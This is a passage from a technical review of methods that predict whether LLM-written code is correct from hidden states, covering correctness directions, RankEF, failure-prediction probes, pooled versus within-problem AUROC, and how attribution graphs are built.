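The results for output probability suggest that this shortcut was available on BigCodeBench. A score unrelated to correctness would pick the reference solution about 25% of the time, but output probability picked it only about 5% of the time, because the four models nearly always gave one of the model-written programs a higher probability. Reference solutions must therefore differ from the other programs in some systematic way that affects these probabilities. A direction that captured only this difference could still score highly, because the labels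 would set its sign so that unusual code counted as correct. On HumanEval, output probability was right 21 to 37% of the time, so the shortcut was probably less useful there.

The synthetic set offers a partial check, because the same model wrote both programs in each pair, so a direction fitted on it can't reflect differences between authors. On HumanEval, directions fitted on this set averaged 44% over the four models, close to the 49% for directions fitted on HumanEval itself. On BigCodeBench, the average fell from 53% to 24%, which is chance level. This drop would be expected if much of the BigCodeBench signal came from authorship, but the synthetic set's five simple tasks may also be too few, or too different from BigCodeBench's library tasks, to give a useful direction.

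Ribeiro and colleagues tested the problem more directly with pairs of programs that differed only in the fault. They introduced small bugs into reference solutions, for instance by replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests. Directions fitted on these pairs could be used to distinguish the original from its altered copy in 83.3% of new pairs on BigCodeBench, compared with 50% for guessing.

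The same directions did badly on the original four-option test. On BigCodeBench they picked the reference solution 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on reference solutions and model-written failures. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, 47.6% compared with 52.8%. (All these directions were fitted using the difference of averages, and the figures are averaged over models and settings.) Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench tasks instead of on the altered programs raised the BigCodeBench figure from 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the gap.

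These results fit the authorship explanation but don't establish it. The researchers' own explanation is that spotting a small change in a program is a different problem from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. One of their checks is also some evidence against authorship. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite the faulty programs while keeping the faults, and added these versions to the fitting pairs. Some of the wrong programs then had a model's style, so accuracy on BigCodeBench should have risen if style were the whole signal, but it stayed at 19.0%. However, a rewritten reference solution probably still resembles the original more than a program written from scratch does.

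Fitting the direction on correct and incorrect programs from the same model would be better. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does this by pairing passing and failing candidates for the same problem. The discussion of transfer covers its results.

### Ranking a model's own programs

In another experiment, Ribeiro and Devanbu removed the difference in authorship at the testing stage by having each model write ten programs for every test task. They then used the direction to rank those programs. They kept the directions from the first of the ten splits, so the correct examples used in fitting were still reference solutions, except in the synthetic set. The test covered 121 HumanEval tasks and 367 BigCodeBench tasks.

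The table shows how often the top-ranked program passed the tests. RankEF is a ranking model described below.

| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Output probability | Direction fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 64.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 28.1% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
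| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

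The best result is Qwen's 85.1% on HumanEval, about 20 points above picking one of the ten programs at random. But the researchers sampled those programs at temperature 1, which makes a model choose improbable tokens more often and so write more varied programs. When Qwen wrote a single program per task at temperature 0.2, it also passed 85.1% of the tasks. Writing and ranking ten programs therefore took more computation without making the top-ranked program more likely to pass.

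Ranking also gave the other models little benefit over generating a single low-temperature program. On HumanEval, single programs from the four models passed 60% of tasks on average. The top-ranked programs passed 56% with the direction fitted on HumanEval and 59.5% with the one fitted on synthetic tasks. Ranking by output probability, which required no fitting, gave 57%.

On BigCodeBench all the figures are below 10%, mainly because the researchers kept only tasks that three stronger models failed. The direction fitted on BigCodeBench itself picked the reference solution more than half the time in the four-option test, but when it ranked a model's own programs, it did worse than a random choice for all four models. The direction fitted on synthetic tasks, which was at chance in the four-option test, had the highest average of the three. This reversal is further evidence that authorship helped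 in the four-option test, but it rests on few successes. For Mistral, 1.4% is 5 tasks and 3.5% is 13.

Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest another reason for the reversal, which is that a model's internal signal may be more consistent on code it wrote itself. Choosing between candidates for the same problem is also hard with other methods, as the experiments on predicting failure will show.

### Looking at the top five

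Scores are higher when a task counts as solved if any of the five highest-ranked programs passes. With the direction fitted on HumanEval, Mistral rises to 64.5% and Qwen to 95.0%. Both are close to the maximum possible, since at least one of the ten programs was correct for 67.8% of Mistral's tasks and 95.9% of Qwen's. On BigCodeBench, Qwen reaches 16.9% with the direction fitted on BigCodeBench, and OpenCoder reaches 21.0% with the synthetic one. With a single low-temperature program per task, Qwen solved 7.4% of tasks and OpenCoder 11.4%.

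Much of this gain comes from having five attempts. If two of ten programs are correct, one chosen at random is correct 20% of the time, while five chosen at random include a correct one 78% of the time. It is therefore more useful to compare the direction with another method of choosing five programs, such as RankEF. For Mistral, RankEF's top five solved 59.5% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 64.5% for the direction. On BigCodeBench, RankEF's top five solved 8.2% of tasks for Mistral and 9.0% for CodeLlama, compared with 10.4% and 9.5% for the synthetic direction.

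A list of five would suit a developer who can test each program but wants to test fewer than ten. Without tests, the developer would still have to work out which of the five is correct.

### RankEF, a trained ranker

RankEF is a separate language model that learns to rank programs from the results of running other programs. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the Chaff*, built it from the 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5+. They generated 100 programs for each training problem in APPS, a benchmark of competition-style tasks, and ran them. The ranker learns to label each program as correct, as giving the wrong output or as crashing. It also learns to write a short description of what went wrong, such as the input, the expected output and the actual output. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

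L = (1 − λ) × L(label) + λ × L(description)

Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on describing the error. RankEF ranks new programs only by their predicted probability of being correct, without running them. For CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, they report that RankEF's top choice out of 100 programs passed 30.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for a random choice.

Ribeiro and Devanbu trained their own copy of RankEF because no finished version was available. When the best of the three directions was used for each model, its top choice was correct more often than RankEF's for all four models on HumanEval, by 1 to 7 tasks out of 121, and for three of the four on BigCodeBench. When the direction fitted on HumanEval was used for every model, the average was 56.4%, compared with 56.6% for RankEF.

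Their version of RankEF may also be a weak baseline. On HumanEval it did worse than random choice for every model except Qwen. The researchers checked it against the original and found slightly higher accuracy for CodeLlama, which they attribute to ranking 10 programs instead of 100. But random choice also scored higher in their experiment (35.5%) than in Sun and colleagues' (25.0%), so the higher accuracy doesn't show that their version works as well as the original. The researchers also trained a single ranker on programs written by CodeT5+, whereas Sun and colleagues recommend a separate ranker for each model because models make different kinds of errors.

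The direction's advantage in setup time is much clearer. Reproducing RankEF took 72 GPU-hours to generate programs, 10 CPU-hours to run them and 90 GPU-hours to train the ranker. Finding a direction and choosing its layer took an average of 3.75 seconds. Scoring is slower with the direction, at 0.4 seconds per task compared with 0.2, but the researchers calculate that RankEF would have to rank programs for about 3 million tasks before its faster scoring made up for its longer setup. These figures leave out the work of obtaining labelled pairs for the direction, which is small if a benchmark already supplies them. Each model needs its own direction, while one RankEF model can rank programs from several generators, including those available only through an API.

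### The headline improvements

Ribeiro and Devanbu report that their strongest ranking variant improved on a single low-temperature program by an average of 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench. These are relative improvements, so solving 15% of tasks instead of 10% would count as 50%. The averages can't refer to the top-ranked program alone, because on HumanEval even the best direction for each model gives that program an average relative improvement of only about 2%. They probably also include results in which several programs per task had a chance to pass. On BigCodeBench, random selection improved by 32.5% on the same measure, so a large part of the 51.1% doesn't come from the direction.

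The word "strongest" matters too, because the three directions often gave very different results. For OpenCoder on HumanEval, the top-ranked program passed 80.2% of the time with the synthetic direction and 63.6% with the one fitted on HumanEval. For Qwen, the MBPP+ direction gave 28.1% and the other two gave 85.1%. A developer would have to choose a direction before knowing these results, and the four-option test would have been a poor guide. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on that benchmark did best on the test for every model but was, on average, the worst of the three at picking a single program.

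The same kind of selection affects the reported gains in the four-option test. On HumanEval, the reported improvement over the best baseline is 8.7 to 26.2 percentage points, using the synthetic direction for Qwen and OpenCoder. Using the HumanEval-fitted direction for all four models gives a lower but still substantial range of 7.5 to 23.9 points.

Ribeiro and Devanbu state that only a few comparisons in the ranking experiment were statistically significant. They also used a single split of the data for it. In the four-option test, Mistral's accuracy on BigCodeBench had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across the ten splits, so another split could well have changed which method came first in the ranking experiment.

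## Predicting failure before any code is written

OPENIA, AutoProbe and the correctness direction all score programs that already exist. Di Cicco tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 can show in advance that the model will fail. The model made a first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and passed 40.1% of them. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. (Reposts of the paper's first version give 0.931, which the revised version replaces.)

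All candidate programs for a problem share this hidden state, so the probe can only detect properties of the problem, such as its difficulty, or how well the model solves problems of that kind.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the result

Di Cicco rescaled the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, then used PCA to keep the directions that account for 95% of the variation. Di Cicco fitted a linear probe to the result, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. That left two settings to choose, the layer (from 29 to 36) and the strength of the penalty. Trying every combination on the test tasks and reporting the best one would make the probe look better than it is, because some combinations do well by luck.

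Nested cross-validation avoids this by making the choice using only the training data. Di Cicco set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each combination of settings, Di Cicco trained a probe on four parts and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for scoring. Di Cicco then trained a probe on all five parts, using the combination with the best average score, and tested it once on the tasks set aside. The figure of 0.881 is the average over 50 repetitions with new random splits.

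The choice of layer mattered little. Layer 30 was best in 16 of the 50 repetitions, more than any other layer, but in a separate comparison the eight layers' cross-validated AUROCs all lay between 0.873 and 0.878. The 95% interval of 0.881 ± 0.008 covers only the variation between splits. All 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so a new set of tasks could change the result by more than 0.008.

### Prompt length and other explanations

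Prompt length alone predicts success to some extent in this data, so the probe might simply measure length. Di Cicco checked this with residualization, which removes from each number in the hidden state whatever a straight-line relationship with length can predict. If h is one of the 2,560 numbers and n is the number of tokens in the prompt, the probe receives

r = h − (a + b × n)

Di Cicco estimated a and b separately for each number, using only the training tasks. For example, if the line predicts 0.7 for a 500-token prompt and the actual value is 0.9, the probe receives the difference, 0.2.

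Length explains only a small part of the signal. Removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. This leaves any nonlinear relationship in place, but length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and none of the three nonlinear models Di Cicco tried on length did better.

Di Cicco did not control for anything else, most importantly the difficulty of the problem. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco doesn't report how well these labels alone predict success, or how well the probe does among problems of the same level. The length of the answer could also matter, because Di Cicco limited answers to 1,024 tokens. The model would fail any problem that needed a longer answer, however well it understood the problem, and hidden states at the end of a prompt carry some information about how long the answer will be.

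Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran a similar experiment with a stronger baseline. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether at least one of five answers to a LiveCodeBench problem would pass. The baseline was a classifier trained only on TF-IDF features of the problem statement, which weight each word by how often it appears there and how rare it is in other problems. For the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the baseline. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the baseline did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81.

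Prompt length gave only 0.59 to 0.64 for these three models, a much weaker baseline than the words. The models and problem sets differ from Di Cicco's, but a good part of the 0.881 could probably also be obtained from the text of the problem. But the hidden states also contain some information about what is hard for the model in particular. With GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted the model's failures better than difficulty scores based on students' results.

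### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

Researchers need several candidates for each problem and two versions of AUROC to test whether a score is informative about individual programs. Pooled AUROC compares every passing candidate with every failing one across all problems. Within-problem AUROC compares only candidates for the same problem, so it excludes problems where every candidate passes or every candidate fails. Both versions count a tie as half a correct ranking.

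Suppose that a model writes ten candidates for each of two problems. Nine pass on the easy problem and one passes on the hard problem. A score gives every candidate for the easy problem 0.9 and every candidate for the hard problem 0.1. There are ten passing and ten failing candidates, and so 100 pairs:

| Passing candidate | Failing candidate | Number of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
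| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90. All 18 within-problem pairs are ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 9/18 = 0.50, the same as guessing. Despite its high pooled AUROC, the score can't help anyone find the one good candidate for the hard problem.

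Real tasks can produce exactly these numbers. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two tasks from the Django web framework that a coding agent attempted ten times each. (A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests over many steps.) It solved one task nine times and the other once. They also show how the two measures are related:

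A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(between)

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, and A(between) is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. In the two-problem example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. It is about 0.07% in one of the datasets, which has 500 problems and ten attempts at each. If the ranking between problems stayed the same, improving the ranking within problems from chance to perfect would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

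With only one attempt per problem, w is zero. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that this design can measure only differences between problems. Di Cicco's experiment used this design, but more attempts would not have changed the probe's within-problem result, because any score computed from the prompt alone is the same for all candidates and gets exactly 0.50.

The distinction still matters once a model has started its answer. Bulut rebuilt a published experiment in which a probe predicts from the first four tokens whether an answer to a mathematics problem will be correct, using 256 answers from one model to each of 128 problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a smaller drop for the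 logit gap, a confidence score computed from the model's output rather than its hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.799 pooled and 0.583 within questions.

### How well code predictors rank candidates for one problem

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges measured both pooled and within-problem AUROC for code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote up to ten candidate programs per problem, and the researchers compared five ways of scoring them, including output confidence, a probe and a correctness direction. When they trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another, the pooled AUROCs for program correctness ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and the within-problem AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.64.

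Even a within-problem AUROC of 0.64 brings only a small practical gain. If a model solves a problem half the time and writes two independent candidates, both are correct 25% of the time and exactly one is correct 50% of the time. Choosing the candidate with the higher score then gives a correct program 25% + 50% × 0.64 = 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

For Qwen3-Coder, output confidence, which needs no training on labelled programs, had the best within-problem AUROC, at 0.629. The trained methods did better than output confidence only for GPT-OSS-20B, and only when the language stayed the same, with within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78. This shows that hidden states can carry useful information about individual candidates.

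### Reading the prompt, the code or a verdict

Campos and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from the end of the prompt, the end of the finished code, and a separate pass in which the model reads the problem and the program and judges whether the program is correct. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

| Model and reading position | Same language, pooled | Same language, within | New language, pooled | New language, within |
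|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, end of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder, end of code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder, judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, end of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, end of code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, judging pass | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |

For Qwen3-Coder in the same language, a probe at the end of the prompt, which has no information about the program, has about the same pooled AUROC as a probe on the finished code. But the within-problem AUROC rises from 0.514 at the end of the prompt to 0.620 on the finished code, so the code adds information that the pooled AUROC doesn't show.

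The within-problem values at the end of the prompt should all be exactly 0.50, because the candidates share the prompt. They range from 0.478 to 0.531, probably because small rounding differences between runs break the ties. Differences of about 0.03 may therefore mean little here, and the 0.540 and 0.553 for Qwen3-Coder's judging pass are weak evidence that it can rank candidates. The 0.540 is also below the 0.58 to 0.64 in the main comparison, and it is unclear why.

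For GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, reading the finished code instead of the prompt raises the pooled AUROC from 0.720 to 0.864 in the same language. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found a weaker signal before generation in this model, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.71 on LiveCodeBench. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so more of the computation that determines whether it succeeds happens after the prompt.

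Reading the hidden states at the end of the code works about as well as a separate judging pass in most columns, so a developer who already has those states from generation could often skip the extra pass.

### Agreement among several candidates

If a model knows how to solve a problem, its candidates might resemble each other more than if it is guessing. EigenScore measures this resemblance in the hidden states. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each of m candidates and computes

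E = (1/m) × log det(Σ + αI)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the m hidden states vary around their average, and αI adds a small constant to its diagonal so the logarithm stays finite. The determinant (det) grows as the hidden states spread out, so a low E means the candidates agree. EigenScore needs no correctness labels. It gives one score to the whole problem, so it can't rank the candidates.

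Campos and colleagues used it to predict whether at least half of a problem's candidates would pass. They compared it with the five other methods, averaging each method's scores over the same candidates.

| Model and benchmark | EigenScore | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.504 | 0.877 to 0.912 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.658 | 0.671 to 0.682 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.660 | 0.698 to 0.808 |
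| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 0.518 | 0.622 to 0.712 |

These AUROCs are for predictors trained and tested on the same benchmark. EigenScore was close to chance in two of the four cases and was never the best predictor. Agreement in the hidden states may be a poor guide to correctness in code, because a model can make the same mistake every time and correct programs can look quite different from each other. Sampling several candidates to compute EigenScore also seems hard to justify when, for Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the prompt works well without any samples.

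### Longer tasks with coding agents

An agent's run produces many more hidden states to probe. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by agents built on Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Linear probes predicted, with AUROCs of up to 0.83, whether the current version of the code passed its tests. Other probes did better than chance at predicting properties the code would have up to about 25 steps later.

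The researchers interpret this as the model anticipating edits it has not yet written. Two simpler explanations remain possible. The researchers kept all runs of a task in either the training or the test data, which stops a probe from memorising tasks, but it could still recognise hard ones. The probe could also be measuring the correctness of the current code, since a typical run had only two edits in about 50 steps and the code may often be unchanged 25 steps later.

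Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reanalysed runs from this dataset, ten for each of 500 tasks. They trained linear probes on hidden states from the first ten turns to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. Within tasks, the probes performed at about chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, but it was also at chance within tasks. These results suggest that hidden states early in a run are of little use for predicting how that run will end. They don't directly contradict Silva and colleagues, who predicted the state of the code at a given step.

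### Checking problems and choosing candidates

These predictors largely detect whether a model tends to fail on a problem, which is enough to decide which problems need more attention. A developer could test the answers to risky problems more thoroughly, or give those problems to a stronger model or a person. An early warning can also prevent wasted attempts. In Di Cicco's experiment, up to four retries succeeded on only 20 of the 266 tasks that Qwen3-4B had failed at first.

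Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to estimate each model's chance of solving a math problem, then sent the problem to the model with the best balance of estimated success and cost. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. They did not test it on code, where the probes' signal for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker, which could reduce the savings.

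For coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated ways to allocate 2 million tokens by replaying recorded runs of Qwen3.6. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of them on average, while starting with the tasks that Laguna had solved most often, relative to the tokens they required, solved 167. The simulation used token counts that nobody would know beforehand, and past results rather than hidden states, so it shows how useful it is to know which tasks a model can solve, but not how useful a probe would be. In a similar simulation with Laguna, stopping runs that looked likely to fail did not help. The researchers estimated that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for early stopping to be worthwhile, while existing monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage.

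The predictor is much less useful for choosing among candidates for one problem, especially in a language it was not trained on. Accepting a program without testing it is risky for the same reason. In the two-problem example, the failing candidate for the easy problem scores as high as the nine that pass.

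## How an attribution graph of a line of code is built

An attribution graph splits the computation behind one predicted token into parts and estimates how much each part contributed to later parts and to the prediction. It is meant to show where the information in a hidden state came from and whether the model uses it. A probe can detect that the information is there, but can't show either of these things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current form of the method, building on earlier work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda.

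In one example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. A probe might find the answer, 95, in a hidden state, but the graph showed two main routes to that answer. One computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the model that represented the 6, it answered 98, changing only the last digit. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91, so the graph captured the mechanism only roughly.

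For code, a graph might show why a model made a particular mistake. In the odd-elements example, the faulty program starts its range at 1 instead of 0. A graph could in principle show whether the word "odd" in the task made the model more likely to write 1.

### Building the graph step by step

The first step is to replace each MLP layer with a transcoder. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate the MLP by way of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. (A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state instead of imitating a computation.) If h′ is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes

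f = g(W_enc h′ + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. The function g sets most of the results to zero, for example by keeping only the largest, and the list f holds the resulting activation of each feature. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the output. The result m̂ approximates m, the true output of the MLP.

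Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. The studies of reasoning and code discussed below and in the next section used per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP.

The imitation is imperfect, so the researcher adds an error term, which is whatever the transcoder missed:

e = m − m̂

Adding e to m̂ restores the true output exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the modified model then behaves identically to the original, but only on the input used to compute the errors.

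The next step is to freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation (which rescales the vectors between steps) at their values for this input. Both normally depend on the hidden states. Freezing them makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on later features.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from node i to node j has the weight

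w(i→j) = a(i) × [v_in(j) · J v_out(i)]

Here a(i) is the activation of the source, and v_out(i) is the vector it writes, which for a feature is its column of W_dec. The matrix J maps that vector through the frozen model to the target's input. The vector v_in(j) is the direction the target responds to, which for a feature is its row of W_enc. The bracketed term is therefore the linear effect of one unit of source activation on the target. Tokens and error terms have no activation, so a(i) is 1 for them.

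Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step prunes the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library that builds such graphs for popular open-weight models.

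### A graph with five nodes

Suppose a model is writing the correct odd-elements program and has reached `idx%2==`, where the next token should be `0`. In this invented example, the pruned graph has five nodes: the word "even" from the task, feature 1 (even positions), feature 2 (write a zero), an error term from the same layer as feature 1, and the output `0`.

| Edge | Source activation | Linear effect | Edge weight |
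|---|---|---|---|
| "even" → feature 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature 1 → feature 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error → feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 → output | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 → output | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Error → output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the constants are zero, the edges into a feature add up to its activation. Feature 2 receives 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, its activation in the fifth row. The output receives −0.5 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.0, the score that the model then converts into a probability.

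The density of a graph is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, here 6 / (5 × 4) = 0.3. It can't exceed 0.5 in a graph like this one, because edges only run forwards.

He and colleagues also compute the ratio of error influence to feature influence. They add up the absolute weights of all edges that leave error nodes and divide by the same sum for features. In the example, this gives (0.5 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 3.0) = 0.22. They suggest that faulty code is more likely when the ratio is high, because the interpretable features then account for less of the computation. But a high ratio could also mean that the transcoder was trained on little similar text.

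To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues also count indirect effects. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, 75% of the output's input then comes from feature 2, 12.5% from feature 1 and 12.5% from the error. Feature 2 gets two thirds of its own input from feature 1 and one third from the error. The influence of feature 1 on the output is the sum over both routes, 0.125 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.625, and that of the error is 0.125 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.375. If N is the matrix of scaled edges, this formula does the same for every pair of nodes at once:

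N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Feature 2 has an influence of 0.75, and "even" has an influence of 0.625 because it acts only through feature 1. The error term has the least influence, so pruning would remove it first.

### What the graph leaves out

The influence of the input tokens on the output, 0.625 in the example, is called the replacement score and measures the graph's quality. The remaining 0.375 starts at an error node, which has no inputs, so nobody can trace it further back. For a prompt that the model completes with the word "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, which means that nearly two thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph came from error nodes. Newer open tools score higher with cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 on two small models.

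Unusual text makes the problem worse. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information, because the researcher has frozen the attention patterns. In one example, the model was asked which of three options was the year World War II ended, and correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the "B" in the question, but not to whatever made the model attend to that option. This could be a serious gap for code. A model that writes `lst[i]` has to pick the right variable from several earlier ones, and much of that choice probably happens in attention.

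A standard attribution graph also leaves out inactive features. If a model writes code that doesn't handle an empty list, the cause might be a feature that should have been active but wasn't, and the graph would not contain it.

### How faithful the graphs are

The error terms guarantee that the output matches the original model's on the given input, so a match is not evidence that the transcoders work as the original MLPs do. One test is to run the model with the transcoders but without the error terms. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most probable next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own set of prompts. Easier tokens may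 explain part of the difference.

A stricter test is to change something inside both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the error terms in place. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also switched off features in the original model one at a time, on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own experiment.

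More recent evidence on per-layer transcoders is less favourable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared how the outputs of a transcoder and of the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two responses was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the MLP. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

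Researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had about 256,000 features, but only about 20,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for about 20% of all activations. Retraining the transcoder might therefore change many of the features in a graph.

Instead of training transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the original neurons, used only the most active ones and trained a linear correction. Their method matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

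They studied only models without instruction tuning, and their faithfulness test covers small changes to the input, not larger interventions. Low faithfulness also matters less for a classifier that only detects errors, because such a classifier, like a probe, can rely on correlation.

### From graphs to a correctness test

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained such a classifier in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), and He and colleagues later adapted the method to lines of code. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved three kinds of problems step by step, and the classifier predicted whether each step was correct. The problems were Boolean expressions such as `(True or False) and True`, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

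For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if an automatic check and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed on it. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number counts as correct.

They built one graph per step, at the step's last token, and pruned it to about 80% of the total influence. They then summarised each graph as a fixed list of numbers in three groups:

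- **Overall statistics:** the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and how spread out the probabilities are.
- **Node statistics:** the average and maximum activation, the influence of features and error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Shape:** density, the length of the shortest path from input to output, and how far the paths run through a few central nodes.

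The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, used only these numbers and no information about what individual features represent. The table compares it with the best score based on output probabilities and the best probe on hidden states, with wrong steps as the positive class.

| Task | Wrong steps | Output score, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Graph classifier, AUROC | Graph classifier, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
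| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.759 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.544 | 0.925 | 37% |
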